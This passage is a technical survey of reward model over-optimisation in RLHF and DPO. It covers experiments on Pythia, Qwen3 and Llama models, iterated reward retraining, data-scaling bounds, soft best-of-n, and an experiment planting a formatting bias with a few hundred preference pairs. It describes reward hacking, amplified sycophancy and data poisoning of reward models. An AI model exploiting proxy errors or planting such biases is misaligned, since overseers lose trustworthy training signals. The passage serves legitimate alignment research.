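The team fine-tuned the three Pythia sizes on TL;DR, then trained each size with each of the three objectives at seven values of β, 63 combinations in all. Every run made one pass through about 92,000 human preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

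For all three objectives, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak constraint did best after about 25% of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. With batches of 128 pairs, that is roughly 180 updates, only about 30 after the learning rate reached its full value. The team tested a few checkpoints in each run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. Still, the decline began before any pair was used twice, so repetition cannot have caused it.

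Over-optimisation depended on both model size and training objective. The 1-billion-parameter policies had low win rates, diverged much further than larger ones at the same β, and over-optimised almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies over-optimised less, and with IPO they showed little or no over-optimisation. IPO also kept divergence lower in general, as expected, because its objective penalises an excessive gap. The same rise and fall appeared when the team trained Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on conversations with an assistant, so it was not specific to Pythia or to summarisation.

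Both TL;DR studies found the smallest models most vulnerable, but neither can separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. In DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network, and Huang and colleagues always paired a policy with a proxy of equal size. Gao and colleagues had found that proxy size mattered and policy size hardly did. A later run by Ono and colleagues suggests that a policy can still improve when trained against a small proxy. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 1-billion-parameter proxy, and its win rate rose from 46.4% to 87.3%, though they used only one seed.

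### How well OpenAI's curve fits

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning equation to their results, using win rate in place of gold reward. The equation's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning equation. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n equation is also a quadratic in d, so the DPO results give little reason to prefer one of the two equations over the other.

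The measurements are also too noisy for a fine distinction. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, not counting variation between seeds. Win rates are also bounded between 0% and 100%, so the fitted coefficients are not comparable with those for gold reward.

A developer could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but it came entirely from larger models being better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative.

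Summary length explains part of what the policies learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted more of the variation in implicit reward in small models and in models held close to the starting model. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features when it has limited capacity or cannot move far from the starting model. Yet adding a length correction to the objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

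### Why unseen responses escape the loss

In RLHF with a separate proxy, the policy produces new responses and exploits the proxy's errors on them. DPO produces no new responses during training, so its decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues propose that it happens because preference pairs leave the rewards of most responses undetermined.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses, of which only A and B appear in the data. People preferred B to A, and β is 0.1. The starting probabilities below come from the paper, but the two trained policies are invented.

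| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (unseen) | KL divergence (nats) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cautious policy | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Drifting policy | 4% | 10% | 86% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

In both trained policies, B is 2.5 times as probable as A, so their losses are equal. The cautious policy has learned the preference without changing the probability of C. The drifting policy has made even the preferred response less probable and mostly writes C. It gives C the highest implicit reward of the three responses, although no training pair contained C.

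Each pair constrains only the difference between two rewards. A dataset with 92,000 pairs covers a tiny fraction of the possible summaries, so many policies can fit it equally well. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. Contradictory labels are enough to meet one of these conditions. If one pair ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, the loss is lowest when A and B have equal rewards, however much probability the policy gives to C, a response outside the data.

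The KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not single out one of the trained policies in the table. Each is exactly the optimal penalised policy for its own implicit reward, and the data do not determine which implicit reward is right. PPO samples from the current policy and penalises the divergence of those samples, so it would penalise the drifting policy for writing C so often. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) supports this distinction. In its TL;DR experiments with Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a method that applied its KL penalty to fresh samples ended with a much lower divergence than DPO.

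### What moves probability towards unseen responses

An undetermined reward allows the policy to drift but doesn't explain why training would make it drift. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a response absent from the data receives no preference signal. Its probability can still change, because the model uses the same weights for all responses and their probabilities must add up to one. For example, if the preferred and rejected responses are very similar, an update that makes the rejected one less likely may also make the preferred one less likely. The lost probability must then go to other responses.

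Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a toy problem small enough to track every possible output. A small recurrent network learned to choose a path through a branching tree, first from three demonstrations and then from a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference data. The amount varied between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well.

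*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example whose result can be calculated. With the paper's parameter n set to 10, the starting model writes a mediocre response half the time, an excellent one 5% of the time, one particular bad response 5% of the time, and other bad responses the rest of the time. If the data consist of ten pairs, there is a 12% chance that they include neither the excellent response nor that particular bad one. The model can represent only two rewards, the true one and one that swaps the scores of these two responses. When both responses are missing from the data, the pairs fit both rewards equally well.

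If training settles on the wrong reward with β = 0.1, the bad response rises from 5% to 94% of outputs, the mediocre one falls from 50% to 6%, and average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Every response that appeared in the data becomes less probable. The example is deliberately unlucky, since the tie could have gone the other way, but it shows how a policy can give high probability to a response about which the data contain no evidence.

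Huang, Zhan and colleagues blame the weakness of the KL penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this penalty allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to roughly e^(1/β), or 22,000 at β = 0.1. They add a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster as a response becomes more likely than it was under the starting model. This limits the increase to a factor roughly proportional to 1 + 1/β.

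However, a fall in the probability of preferred responses is not always a sign of damage. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against an estimate of that fall, the win rates again rose and then declined, so some loss of probability accompanied improvement. Im and colleagues offer a reason from their work with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Much of the fall came from a few tokens in each response, whose log-probabilities often dropped by about 10, while those of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction.

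As a remedy, Im and colleagues penalise changes in the combined probability of the two responses in each pair. In the three-response example, the cautious policy keeps this total at 70% and would incur no penalty, whereas the drifting policy lowers it to 14%. In practice, they adjust the probabilities for length, because long responses otherwise have tiny probabilities that are very sensitive to small changes. The penalty reduced the fall in the preferred responses' probability, and on the Llama model it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, by more than a fifth.

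## Retraining the reward model in rounds, and where each round starts

A more direct way to deal with unfamiliar responses is to collect labels for them. In iterated RLHF, which companies use widely, developers pause policy training, collect preferences on the policy's current responses, retrain the proxy and optimise again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied whether this process ends over-optimisation or only postpones it.

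### Why a proxy loses accuracy as the policy changes

The proxy is usually trained on pairs of texts from the starting model, then used to score text from a policy that has moved away from that model. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. In the following invented example, the proxy can score summaries only by length, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points per sentence.

| Summary length | True quality | Share of starting model's outputs | Share of later policy's outputs |
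|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 sentences | 8 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 sentences | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 sentences | 5 | 10% | 30% |

In pairs from the starting model, the longer summary is better four times as often as the shorter one, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer summaries, and average quality rises from 6.5 to 6.8. But in pairs from this later policy, the shorter summary is better three times as often as the longer one. If training on this proxy continues until the policy writes only five-sentence summaries, average quality falls to 5.

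More labels for the starting model's summaries would not help, because this proxy would reward length no matter how many it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the argument more generally in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a proxy cannot represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits one policy's outputs is usually not the best fit for another's. Training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the starting model. A more flexible proxy could avoid this problem, but with a limited number of pairs it would still have been trained on few responses like those the policy later writes.

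In Ono and colleagues' experiments on TL;DR, Pythia proxies of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters performed about equally well at first, but both lost accuracy during policy training, the smaller one much faster. Distribution shift would explain this, but so might the policy's outputs becoming more similar to one another.

### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against proxies built on Pythia models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Their gold model was the one Coste and colleagues used. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The team then trained a new proxy for five passes through the data and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

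They repeated this for four rounds and ran most configurations with eight seeds. They used four seeds for the one configuration that used only the newest data and newest proxy and restarted each round from the supervised model. One seed of one configuration took about 35 hours on an A100 processor, plus 18 hours for gold scoring.

The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by 0.02 points. With such a weak penalty, the policy over-optimised severely in the first round, and its average gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats.

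The most successful configuration trained each proxy on the pairs from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given divergence. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round. Every configuration still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

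Gao and colleagues had predicted that iteration would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. New labels train the proxy on kinds of text it had not seen before, but because its data is limited, it still makes random errors. A gap that shrinks without closing fits this prediction, though the experiment did not measure the two effects separately.

The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model would be stable if optimising against it and retraining it on the results produced the same model. Known proofs that repeated retraining reaches a stable model assume that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO does not generally satisfy this condition.

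Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, so the team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled both sets to mean 0 and variance 1, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The discrepancy fell as the policy's outputs became more like the text in the proxy's training pairs, then rose again as the policy moved further away, with the fastest rise in the first round.

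Distribution shift would produce this pattern, but the measure does not show whether the models agree about individual responses. If the gold model scored three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the proxy scored them 1, 0 and −1, the discrepancy would be zero.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

By the fourth round, developers have four sets of preference pairs. The team compared training the proxy on the newest set alone, on a sample from all four that was no larger than one set, and on all four together. Using all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and already helped by the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest pairs. It made little difference whether the sample could repeat a prompt or had to use each one exactly once.

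Using the pairs from every round also gives the proxy more data, 4,000 pairs by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The team did not compare this with labelling 4,000 of the starting model's pairs at the outset. The extra pairs may explain much of the advantage, since proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance in OpenAI's experiment. But the two methods that kept the dataset at 1,000 pairs also improved substantially on the first round and avoided its collapse at high divergence, so labels on newer outputs seem to help even when their number stays the same. Keeping all the pairs means that the compute needed to train each proxy grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

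The team also tried combining the old proxies with the newest one by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights to make a single network. With the smaller proxies, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest proxy alone. With the larger ones, both kinds of ensemble improved considerably and, by the fourth round, came close to the results of pooling all the data.

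Each proxy in these ensembles was trained on a different policy's outputs, whereas Coste and colleagues trained all members of their ensembles on the same pairs. An early proxy was not trained on text from later policies, so including it may bring back errors that retraining had removed.

### Where each round starts

The policy itself can begin each round in one of three ways:

- **Reset:** return to the supervised model and optimise against the new proxy from there.
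- **Continue:** start from the policy that the previous round produced.
- **Interpolate:** start from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights.

The interpolation formula is

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous result,

where η lies between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing, and setting it to 0 is the same as resetting. Suppose η is 0.5 and each round moves the weights one unit in the same direction. The four rounds then start at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units from the supervised model, and the last one ends at 2.5. Continuing would end at 4 units and resetting at 1. Interpolation therefore slows the drift without stopping it, and because the KL penalty measures divergence from the start of the current round, it does not count the earlier drift.

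Resetting the policy at the start of each round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, because the policy over-optimised again in the second round and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. This happened even though the proxy reward models were trained on data sampled across all rounds. With the same sampling method and a reset, the policy improved every round.

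Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs become less varied as training continues. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy generates, so if the policy has almost stopped generating good ones, even an accurate new proxy has few to reward.

Interpolation improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. It worked much better with the larger proxies, perhaps because they caused less damage in the early rounds. The team suggests that interpolation might match or overtake resetting after more rounds, but they did not test this. Resetting discards the previous round's policy training and limits how far the policy can improve, because every round restarts from the supervised model.

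The poor results from continuing don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction that retraining the proxy along the way raises the gold reward. Their calculation split a fixed distance into shorter rounds. Here every round ran for the full 6,000 steps, long enough for the policy to over-optimise before the proxy was retrained. Continuing might do better if each round stopped earlier.

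### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining could also make a proxy worse, because the next proxy learns from the policy's outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) models this feedback as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting those outputs. A policy that accounted for this response would maximise the proxy score plus a term, omitted by standard algorithms, for how each output would change the next proxy.

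If the proxy learns by minimising squared error, a simplified version of the missing term is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the proxy score, U is the true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the proxy's weights. The term lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones. Since developers do not know U, the team also devised a version that estimates the error from the proxy's latest update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the old score was probably too high.

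They tested both versions, adapted to preference pairs, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy over 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another Llama model of the same size supplied the preference labels. A Qwen model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Against ordinary iterated training, the version that used the labelling model's judgements in its correction won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The version that estimated the error won 55%, with 374 ties.

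This experiment did not compare retraining the proxy with leaving it unchanged, so it does not show that retraining harmed the language model. The clearest failures came from small simulations, mostly when the proxy was too simple to represent true quality. Increasing the proxy's capacity substantially improved ordinary iterated training. The main simulation also retrained on only the 50 most recent samples, whereas the best AlpacaFarm configuration kept every pair.

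### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are expensive when they come from people. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the proxy on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of responses A and B to prompt x, the importance weight is

w = [π(A|x) · π(B|x)] / [π₀(A|x) · π₀(B|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model. The training program multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the pair by w. The labels can stay the same, because the probability that people prefer A to B does not depend on which model wrote them.

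In the summary example, the starting model writes four- and five-sentence summaries 20% and 10% of the time, and the later policy writes them 40% and 30% of the time. A pair with one summary of each length therefore has a weight of (0.4 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.1) = 6. A pair with one and two sentences has a weight of (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.3) = 1/6. Independent sampling from the starting model produces the long pair 4% of the time and the short pair 24% of the time. Weighting swaps these shares, which gives exactly the later policy's mix. If these were the only pairs, the length-based proxy would learn a score of log(24/4), or +1.8 points per sentence, without the weights, and −1.8 with them.

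The weights change after every policy update, but retraining that often would take too much compute. The team retrained after every 100,000 sampled responses, and each time began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 278,496 pairs from each starting model. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

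| Task and policy | Starting model | Ordinary RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5% | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 71.4 ± 2.9% | 73.6 ± 1.7% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

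The first row covers three seeds, each with its own starting model and preference pairs, and the other rows use one seed. Retraining helped in every case, but much less on AlpacaFarm. On TL;DR, two stages beat ordinary reinforcement learning while using a third fewer sampled responses. Three stages took 19% longer than an ordinary PPO run. In a longer single-seed run, the win rate levelled off at about 75% after four or five stages.

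Much of the improvement came from changing the reference for the KL penalty, not from the weights. In a single-seed comparison on Pythia 1B, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Changing only the reference, while keeping the original proxy, gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. Weakening the penalty throughout an ordinary PPO run also helped, but less than the full method.

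Raw weights are impractical for long responses. If two summaries have 50 tokens each and the policy makes every token 20% more probable, the pair's weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, and the pair would far outweigh all the others. The team therefore used an adjusted ratio that cannot exceed 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001, which made the weights almost uniform. This pair would get a weight of 1.002, and one that had become 80 million times less probable would get 0.98.

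Because the weights were so close to 1, the retrained proxy was trained on nearly the same loss as the original. No ablation retrained the proxy on unweighted pairs, so some of the remaining gain may come from switching to a new proxy with different random errors. Runs with exponents as high as 0.03 also beat PPO, but larger exponents did not give consistently better results than smaller ones. The only test with the full weights was on a two-dimensional toy problem, where three stages produced a policy close to the best possible one.

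Reweighting also provides no information about responses that appear in no preference pair. It requires the probability of each response under the model that generated it, so it does not directly apply to preference data from unknown or mixed sources.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, avoid that requirement by feeding the policy's internal activations into the proxy's scoring layer. After each policy update, they retrain the scoring layer and the added component on the responses the proxy ranked highest and lowest. The method improved the TL;DR win rate by 6.3% over ordinary RLOO. However, the proxy labels the new pairs, so if it confidently overrates a response, the next update trains on that mistake as a correct preference.

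## Preference data: amount, noise and bias

Retraining a proxy requires new labels or a way to reuse old ones. Even with a single round of training, the number of preference pairs and the kind of mistakes in their labels limit how much a policy can gain. Gao and colleagues found that more pairs raised the peak in gold reward, but they could not find a simple equation for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one by asking how far anyone could optimise against a proxy trained on M comparisons.

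### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

Their model has a large pool of possible responses. The gold reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has labels for M pairs of responses, chosen before anyone knew their rewards or the prompt.

The starting model picks among the suitable responses without any information about their rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The optimised policy can use the labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting model must not exceed K nats. Its gain, meaning its average gold reward minus μ, is then at most

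σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Divergence and data each set a ceiling on the gain, and the lower one applies. In an invented example, let σ be 1, p be 0.01 and M be 10,000. The data term is log 201, or 5.3, so the gain cannot exceed 3.26. Allowing more than 5.3 nats of divergence, roughly what best-of-n uses at n = 550, does not raise this ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.90, and data becomes the tighter limit above 7.6 nats, or an n of about 5,400. Collecting ten times as many labels can therefore justify drawing about ten times as many samples, but it raises the ceiling by only 20%.

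### The proof in two halves

The first half of the proof concerns drift. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Let P describe the optimised policy and Q the starting model. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Because the starting model chooses blindly, R is normal under Q, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by t gives

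gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the best bound, σ√(2K).

The second half concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields μ on average. A policy therefore cannot gain more, on average, than it would by always picking the best suitable response that appears in the data. Call the advantage of that response over μ Z, and set Z to zero if no such response is better than μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. Adding up their contributions gives

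average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This bound has the same form as the first, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The square root of a logarithm appears for the same reason as in best-of-n with normally distributed scores.

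### How close a policy can come to the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling if the developer chooses the pairs well. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair among them once. With M = 10,000, that means 141 responses and 9,870 comparisons. Clean labels give the complete ranking of these responses. With noisy labels, the developer can rank each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the errors average out as the number of responses grows. In the limit of large K and M, the gain from this design is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

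The proxy in this proof is also ideal in that it assigns each response its expected gold reward given the labels, so any policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward. Optimising it too hard wastes effort but never lowers quality. The theory explains why gains level off when data are limited, but the decline seen in experiments must come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

Assuming that the rewards are independent is a stronger simplification. If no response appears in more than one pair, a policy in this theory can do no better than choose a response that won its comparison. The average reward of such a response is only 0.56σ above μ, however large M is. A real reward model learns from features that many texts share, which the theory represents only crudely, through p. The experiment that tested the law used pairs without repeated responses, so the evidence for the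 law comes more from how well the equation fits than from the proof.

### Testing the law on Qwen3

The test used 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which the team divided into 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama supplied the gold labels. The proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000.

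To evaluate the proxies, the team drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. They ran best-of-n with every proxy for n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of variation in the peaks that each equation explains.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
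|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the √log M equation had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest one.

√log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by 10% from its value at 10,000 comparisons requires increasing M to about 69,000. The gain need not rise by the same percentage as √log M, because the fitted equation also has a constant, a. For example, if p were 0.01, the theoretical ceiling would rise by 84% over the range of the experiment.

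The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M, because the two functions are almost linearly related over this range of M. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √log M with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M with clean labels. The choice matters for extrapolation, because with a thousand times more data than the largest dataset here, √log M predicts a total improvement from M = 600 of 1.85 times that already observed, while log M predicts 2.11 times.

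The proxies trained on more data also had more prompts and more training updates. The team increased M by adding prompts, so the proxy with 600 comparisons learned from two prompts and the one with 300,000 learned from all 1,000. Each proxy made one pass through its data, with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Part of the improvement may therefore come from longer training or more varied prompts. Gao and colleagues' results make training length a less likely explanation, since repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones.

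The gold scores did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. For four prompts that the team examined, the distributions had longer tails on the low side. The law still fit well, which suggests that it does not depend on exactly normal rewards.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow with log(pM), but they fitted the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. They also found each peak from the gold scores, which a developer would not have. They approximated reinforcement learning without training a policy, by reweighting the stored responses as the ideal policy under a KL penalty would. This gave almost the same R² for the smallest proxy (0.991). Neither method tests whether the results hold for a policy trained with PPO, which can produce responses that the starting model would almost never write.

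### What noisy labels change

For the noisy runs in the table, the team drew each label at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels. Coste and colleagues reversed 25%, but they reversed obvious choices as often as close ones. In the team's noisy runs, most of the errors are between responses with similar gold scores, so the wrongly preferred response is only slightly worse.

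Noise loosened the fit but did not change the general pattern. The theory predicts the same growth with noisy labels, but only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out. Aouad and colleagues suggest that their noisy datasets may have been too small for the errors to average out fully.

Neither noise rate is typical of real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that label noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%, and at 50% the labels would be no better than random. It also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so a single rate for a whole dataset hides large differences between prompts.

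### Thirty-two proxies on Pythia

Even if the average peak rises, some proxies may still be unsafe to optimise. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, examined individual proxies using the responses and gold scores that Coste and colleagues released. They trained 44-million-parameter Pythia proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either clean labels or 25% noise, and repeated each combination with four seeds. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each.

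Gold reward rose and then fell with both clean and noisy labels. The pattern was more marked with noisy labels and more visible with less training data. For some proxies, however, selection lowered gold reward from the start, so the best choice was to ignore the proxy and return a random response. Khalaf and colleagues do not count these cases as reward hacking, because their definition requires an initial improvement. They suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear early, so that gold reward falls from the start. Fewer cases of reward hacking with more data therefore do not necessarily mean that the proxies are better.

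An immediate decline is surprising for a proxy trained on thousands of pairs. With n = 2, selection lowers average gold reward only if the proxy does worse than a coin toss when each choice is weighted by the gold difference between the two responses. Coste and colleagues' proxies picked the better response in 60% to 75% of unseen pairs. The proxies that produced an immediate decline may have failed to learn, which is a different problem from over-optimisation. Testing them on ordinary pairs would show whether they had learned.

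In some runs with noisy labels, gold reward stayed flat or fell at first, then rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" and do not explain it. At the largest n, each point depends almost entirely on the top-ranked response to each prompt, so a late rise could be partly chance.

This experiment and the Qwen3 test also measure the value of different kinds of additional data. All the Pythia pairs came from a collection with 1,000 prompts, so larger datasets mostly contained more responses to the same prompts. In the Qwen3 test, Aouad and colleagues added new prompts and kept the number of pairs per prompt fixed.

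### A softer selection rule

Khalaf and colleagues recommend trusting the proxy less. In soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, the model draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

chance of picking response i = e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λrₙ)).

Here rᵢ is the proxy score of response i, and λ sets how strongly the choice depends on the scores. At λ = 0 all n responses are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. (The original paper defines λ the other way up, as a temperature.)

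To choose λ, Khalaf and colleagues need gold scores for a sample of responses. They replace each proxy score with its percentile, between 0 and 1. A small increase in λ makes candidates with higher percentiles more likely to be selected. This helps as long as gold scores and percentiles have a positive covariance among the n candidates, with each candidate weighted by its current chance of selection. The best λ is where the average of this covariance falls to zero.

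The boiled-egg example shows that switching to percentiles can matter a lot. The table gives the highest average gold score under three rules. For the soft rules, n is so large that sampling luck no longer affects the score.

| Rule | Best setting | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-n | n = 14 | 3.37 |
| Soft, using raw scores | λ of about 0.85 | 2.59 |
| Soft, using percentiles | λ of about 15 | 3.35 |

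The confident wrong answer has a proxy score of 6, two points above the next response. With raw scores, that lead makes the answer too likely even at a modest λ, but converting the scores to percentiles leaves it only slightly ahead.

In the Pythia experiment, the soft rule with a well-chosen λ matched the best result of ordinary best-of-n, and gold reward stayed nearly level as n increased further. A developer could get the same benefit by finding the best n and using it. The soft rule is more useful when n is already fixed, or when changing n by whole samples is too coarse. Tuning either λ or n requires gold scores, which are easiest to get for tasks with checkable answers. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning also reduced reward hacking on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

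Their tuning method assumes that average gold reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. They state this as a theorem for best-of-n with any bounded gold reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose a response has a gold score of 1 if its proxy percentile is between 50 and 90 or above 99.9, and 0 otherwise. Average gold reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if gold reward rises and falls only once as the proxy score increases, but if the relationship is less regular, the method could settle on the wrong turning point.

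### Why bias is different from noise

If 25% of labels are wrong at random, most labels for any comparison will still be right, and enough data will recover the correct ranking. A consistent preference for something irrelevant changes the ranking. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which annotators' condition shifts the chance of preferring one response from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these labels exactly scores that response log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, points higher. This is a small difference for one pair, but if the same shift affects a whole class of prompts, optimisation can exploit it on all of them. More labels from the same annotators only make the estimate of the shift more precise.

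Similarly, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that labellers' bias can tilt the reward towards answers that agree with the user, even in an ideal reward model with unlimited data and capacity.

Formatting is easier to measure than agreement. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formats in several preference datasets. In one dataset of votes by users of a chatbot-comparison site, 38.8% of preferred answers contained a list, against 31.7% of rejected ones. Among answers judged by GPT-4 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, 42.8% of preferred answers used bold text, against 16.8% of rejected ones. Better models may also format more, so these gaps do not prove that judges reward formatting itself. The team therefore tested GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers identical except for bold text. It favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, with each tie counted as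 half a win.

### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured how easily a reward model acquires such a bias by planting one in the preference data. They took up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed the responses that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs whose two responses differed only in that format, always labelling the formatted one as better. At a share of 0.7%, the added pairs number about 500 at most.

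They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Share of planted pairs | Chose bold text, after planting bold pairs | Chose lists, after planting list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
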